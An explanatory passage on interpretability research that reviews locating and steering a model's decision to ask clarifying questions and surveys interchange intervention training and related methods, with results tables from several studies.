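| Steering | None in the model | 73%, 91%, 87% | −2 to −4 |
| Training layers 24–31 | 3.3 million | 84%, 85%, 86% | Within the limit of −10 |
| Training all layers | 15 million | 86%, 78%, 82% | −14, −11, −12 |
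| Written instruction | None | −20%, −1%, −11% | – |

The written instruction made results worse in every run. Training all layers also introduced a new fault. In 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes, the model repeated a question that the user had already answered. Training only the located layers left scores on a 50-item capability test almost unchanged. Steering changed nothing on a smaller test, but it made the model act on ambiguous requests slightly more often.

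A run of either training method passed if it at least halved both the interventions and the burden, lost no more than 10 justified questions, and lowered the capability score by no more than 5 points. Qwen was the exception.

| Model | Located layers: runs passed | All layers: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 (never asked at all) | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 of 3 (12 to 15 fewer justified questions) | 3 of 3 |
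| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 (51 to 92 fewer justified questions) | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 (burden fell too little in the others) | 3 of 3 |

An experiment with Gemma suggests one reason. When the researchers trained only 3 of its 26 layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers trained, it learned never to ask for clarification, and it took 18 for it to learn to ask only when the request was ambiguous. Qwen needed only 8 of its 36 layers to learn this.

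### Two rules that failed

To predict which kind of training would work, Zavattari and colleagues first compared the direction for asking with a "style" direction, the difference between the model's average states when it is told always to ask and when it is told never to ask. The two directions were nearly at right angles in Qwen, with a cosine of about 0.12, while in Gemma the cosine was 0.52. The researchers therefore predicted that training the located layers would work when the cosine was low. OLMo had the lowest cosine, 0.07, but its result was the opposite of what they predicted.

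The researchers then noticed that edits worked best only about halfway through OLMo, compared with about 80% of the way through Qwen and Gemma. Perhaps later layers could undo a change made so early. They tested this on Phi-4, where the cosine rule predicted that local training would pass and the depth rule predicted that it would remove too many justified questions. Both predictions were wrong, because in the first run local training removed only 9 justified questions, which was within the limit, but reduced the burden by just 28%, which was too little to pass. The researchers had committed to a stopping rule and didn't fit a third predictive rule.

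Later runs of Phi-4 gave conflicting results. One lost 11 justified questions, as the depth rule predicted, and another passed every test, as the cosine rule predicted. Phi-4's results vary too much between runs to decide between the rules, but the OLMo result is still evidence against the cosine rule.

The evidence for the located decision falls between that of the other two studies in strength. Setting one value changes whether the model asks and leaves it able to choose the right item, which is stronger evidence than forcing an output word would give. But the researchers didn't test an algorithm for how the model reaches the decision. The obvious candidate, in which ambiguity determines whether the model asks, failed in the two families where they tested it. The training results are weak evidence about whether the location is right, because restricting training to certain layers doesn't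 determine what those layers learn.

The first fault the researchers meant to locate needed no internal edit. In 45% to 67% of episodes, three models repeated a question that the user had already answered. The prompt had left out the model's earlier question, and including it stopped the repetition completely in both models they retested.

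## Training a network to contain the variable

Zavattari and colleagues chose which layers to train, but not what those layers learned. Interchange intervention training (IIT) is meant to control both. Researchers usually search for a variable in a frozen network. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead chose in advance where each variable should sit, then trained the network until swaps there had the effects that the high-level model predicts. Researchers who use this method know from the start where to edit.

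### Training on swaps

The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a high-level model and reserve a part of the network's state for each of its hidden variables.
2. Run the network normally and compute the ordinary task loss, which penalises wrong answers.
3. Pick a variable, draw a base and a source from the training data, and carry out an interchange intervention at the variable's place.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. Its answer, y\*, is the target.
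5. Add the loss for the swap, −log p(y\*), to the task loss, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

In step 5, the gradient flows backwards from the output and splits at the swap. One part continues into the source run, which produced the copied state, and the other into the base run, which produced everything else. Because both runs use the same weights, both contribute to the update of the weights below the swap.

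A tiny network shows what this adds to ordinary training. It takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose we want h₁ to carry p and h₂ to carry q. With p = 0 and q = 1 as the base, and p = 1 and q = 0 as the source, copying h₁ should make the answer "true". But the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%.

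A single training step raised the 0.45 and the 0.5 by about 0.05 each and made "true" slightly easier to reach, after which the IIA was 100%. The step needed gradients from both runs because the 0.45 came from the source run and the 0.5 from the base run. No input produces the state (0.45, 0.5). Such states can activate hidden pathways in a frozen network, but IIT trains the network to handle them.

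Geiger and colleagues prove that if the swap loss is zero on every ordered pair of possible inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, because every swap then gives the predicted answer. The guarantee covers swapping one hidden variable at a time, not two at once. It also covers only the pairs included in the loss, and for most tasks researchers can train on only a small sample of the possible pairs.

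### A digit that points to another digit

Their main example uses pictures of four handwritten digits in a 2 × 2 grid. The top-left digit is a pointer. If it is 0 to 3, the correct answer is the top-right digit. If it is 4 to 6, the answer is the bottom-left digit, and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right digit. The high-level model has a variable for each of the four digits and a rule that uses the first to choose among the others.

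The training pictures never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test used these missing combinations. A network that had learned the general rule would handle them correctly, since every digit appeared in other positions during training.

The researchers used ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. They divided the state of an early layer into quadrants and assigned each digit the quadrant corresponding to its part of the picture. Because all four variables have the same kind of value, the researchers also copied states between different quadrants, for example from the source's bottom left into the base's top right.

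They compared IIT with two other ways of using the same knowledge. Multi-task training added classifiers that were trained to identify the digit in each quadrant. Data augmentation made new pictures by pasting a quadrant of one picture into another, again in any position, and using the high-level model to label the result.

| Training method | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test | IIA, training | IIA, test |
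|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| IIT without swaps between quadrants | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

A near-perfect IIA on the training pairs does not guarantee a high IIA on the test. IIT without swaps between quadrants (last row) had the highest IIA in training and the lowest on the test. These swaps presumably matter because the network encounters some states, such as the one for a 2 at the top right, only through them.

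IIT did only about three points better than data augmentation, I suspect because of where the researchers put the variables. The chosen layer comes after a single convolution, which computes simple local features such as edges, so its state still resembles a picture. The network must do most of the digit recognition later. Copying a quadrant of that state is therefore nearly the same as pasting in part of another picture, which anyone can do without editing the network's internal state. An edit closer to the output would offer more, but the researchers found that placing the variables there was ineffective.

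The language experiments give better evidence that IIT adds something. On the sentence pairs with quantifiers and negations, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to hold the relation between two matching phrases at a chosen place. From layer 6 onwards, both accuracy and IIA were close to 100%. Data augmentation also gave perfect accuracy, but very low IIA. So two networks can give the same answers even though only one of them can be edited at the chosen place. The other may hold the variable somewhere else.

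In a third task, a network turned written commands into movements on a grid. When the training data left out small cylinders, the network got 42% of the commands about them exactly right with standard training, 66% with IIT, and 75% with both IIT and multi-task training. When the data left out targets in one direction, the figures were 0%, 0.3% and 15%.

### Blood glucose after breakfast

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used IIT to train a network to predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. Their high-level model was a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some preclinical trials. It has 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. They built the network from 13 small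 modules, one for each variable, and connected the modules in the same pattern as the variables. They trained it on 160 virtual patients and tested it on 30 others.

The simulator advances in small time steps and contains feedback loops, whereas the network makes its prediction in one step. The researchers therefore collapsed the time steps and removed the terms that created loops. With this modified simulator, IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at all four times. The mean squared error was 96 (mg/dL)² lower at 60 minutes and 128 (mg/dL)² lower at 120 minutes. But the results of individual runs overlapped, and the sample was too small for a significance test.

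With the loops left in, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time. The best network for this version had a typical error of about 37 mg/dL at 60 minutes, compared with about 23 for an earlier model that also used expert knowledge, though that earlier model was tested on only 10 of the 30 patients. The clearest benefit therefore came from training the network on the version without loops, which is a less realistic account of the body.

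The swap loss fell during training but never reached zero. It was highest in the modules for glucose in the blood, glucose in slower-responding tissues and glucose under the skin, so these were the mechanisms the network had learned least well. Esponera and Cinà used the modules for this kind of diagnosis, not for control. In principle, a user could set one of them to predict what would happen if, say, the liver held more insulin. The simulator can already compute this, but a small network might be able to do so on an insulin pump.

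They also warn that IIT will impose a wrong causal model just as readily as a right one.

### When other parts of the network do some of the work

IIT swaps activations only at the places the researcher has assigned to variables, so the rest of the network can also take part in the computation. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-level model that computes 3x + 2. Suppose the assigned neuron holds x, a later neuron outside the alignment doubles it, and the output is the sum of the two plus 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying the assigned neuron's value from the source gives 17, which is correct. But copying the later neuron's value changes the output from 5 to 13, although according to the explanation it should have no effect. The assigned neuron still controls the output as expected, but it doesn't do the whole computation,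 as the explanation claims.

To test whether this happens in practice, they trained small transformers to carry out 16 simple programs until the IIA reached 100%. They then swapped the attention heads and MLPs that the programs didn't use. In the networks trained with ordinary IIT, many of these swaps changed the output.

Their remedy, strict IIT, adds a third loss that penalises the network if swapping a part with no assigned variable changes the answer. After this training, swapping any unassigned part changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for most parts it never did.

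Some unassigned parts still had large effects when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero instead of swapping them. In one network, zeroing the median part changed the output 75% of the time. This may be because a part can contribute the same amount on every input, and swapping preserves that contribution while zeroing removes it. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. But strict IIT keeps the unassigned parts constant only on the inputs used for the task, so they may affect the output on other inputs.

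Strict IIT also swaps only whole attention heads and MLPs, so a network could pass the strict test and still have a dormant pathway like the one in GPT-2's MLP.

The training often fails, too. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied strict IIT to 30 more programs, and 21 of the trained networks didn't reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The paper kept only eight for its benchmark. The networks were all small, with a single program each, so training a large language model this way is likely to be harder.

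In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, such as the language model Llama-3.2-1B, to report the value of one of their own neurons at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers set the neuron to another value, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had apparently learned to guess the value from the text without using the neuron, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

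They then set the neuron to random values during training and trained the model to report those values. This is close to IIT, except that the values come from a chosen range instead of a source input. The training removed most of the bypass, with the largest gains in the middle layers, and the reports also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. A model can therefore learn to give the right answers through a route that bypasses the neuron, and training with interventions can largely prevent this.

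The new route still differs slightly between natural and edited values. The attention heads that carry them overlap but aren't identical, and some heads attend to the neuron's word mainly when someone has set an unusually large value. A successful edit may therefore depend partly on components that don't carry natural values.

### Control by construction

A designer who already knows the right algorithm could often just run it. For the pointer task, the rule fits in three lines, and only recognizing the digits needs a network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) makes the same point when it compares IIT, where the researcher has to supply the structure, with its own method, where networks infer how their parts work from the effects of interventions.

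But the designer doesn't always need a complete algorithm. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) replaces the hand-written model with a trained network, and trains a second network to respond to swaps of internal states as the first does. The designer can do this without knowing what the first network computes, but won't learn what the swapped states mean.

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, needed only labelled concepts. They started with a model that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews and trained a proxy model to give the same ratings. They reserved part of the proxy's state for each of four concepts: food, service, noise and ambiance. Suppose a review praises the service, and someone has rewritten it to complain about the service while keeping the rest. The base is the original review, and the source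 is any other review that complains about the service. When the service part of the state is copied from the source to the base, the proxy must give the rating that the first model gives to the rewritten review. Only the copied state can indicate that the service has changed, so it has to carry that information.

The proxy predicted ratings about as well as the first model, so it could replace that model. Anyone could then change how the proxy represents the service without rewriting the review. The change still requires a source, but training used many different sources for the same change. A single stored state for "bad service" might therefore work on every review, though the researchers drew a new source each time. Similarly, ten stored states might work for any quadrant in the digit network. Tang and colleagues' method needs no source, because it trains on values the researcher sets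 directly.

Side effects are a bigger concern with IIT than with a search in a frozen network, because IIT changes the weights and can alter the network's behavior even when nobody is editing it. The task loss preserves only performance on the task, so Tang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the model's next-word probabilities. Those probabilities still drifted further when they included more neurons or layers in the training.

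They also found that training a network to report one neuron didn't enable it to report neurons or layers left out of the training. Building variables in through training gives control only over the variables someone thought to include, and each new one requires more training data.

No published work seems to have used IIT to give a large, general-purpose language model a variable for controlling its behaviour. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows how to set up IIT for GPT-2 in a few lines of code but reports no results from it. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) used an IIT loss to train a system built on GPT-2 small, with about 450 million trained parameters, to explain the decisions of a classifier of images and text. The classifier stayed frozen, so the training gave no new control over it.
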